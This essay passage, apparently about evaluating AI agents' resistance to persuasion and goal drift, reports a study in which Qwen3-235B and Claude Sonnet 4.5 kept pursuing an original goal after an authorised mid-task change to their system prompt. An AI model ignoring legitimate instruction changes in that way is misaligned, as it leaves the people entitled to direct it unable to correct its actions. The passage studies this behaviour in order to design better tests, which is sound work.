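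Accepting a good argument shouldn't count as a failure. For factual questions, a tester can score good and false corrections separately, as *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* did. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, but the tester can still check whether the agent responds to reasons. If it does, the same argument should have the same effect whether it comes from a supplier or appears as the agent's own earlier view. By that standard, GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in Wang and Koch's experiment, regardless of whether the models' answers to the dilemmas were right.

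An agent also has to accept changes from people who are entitled to make them. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through a task, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A drift test that rewarded only consistency would have counted this as a success.

An agent that acts for somebody else can find an argument convincing without acting on it. If the supplier's agent has a good case for more flexible records, the purchasing agent could pass it on to the office manager and keep checking deliveries until the company changes its instructions.
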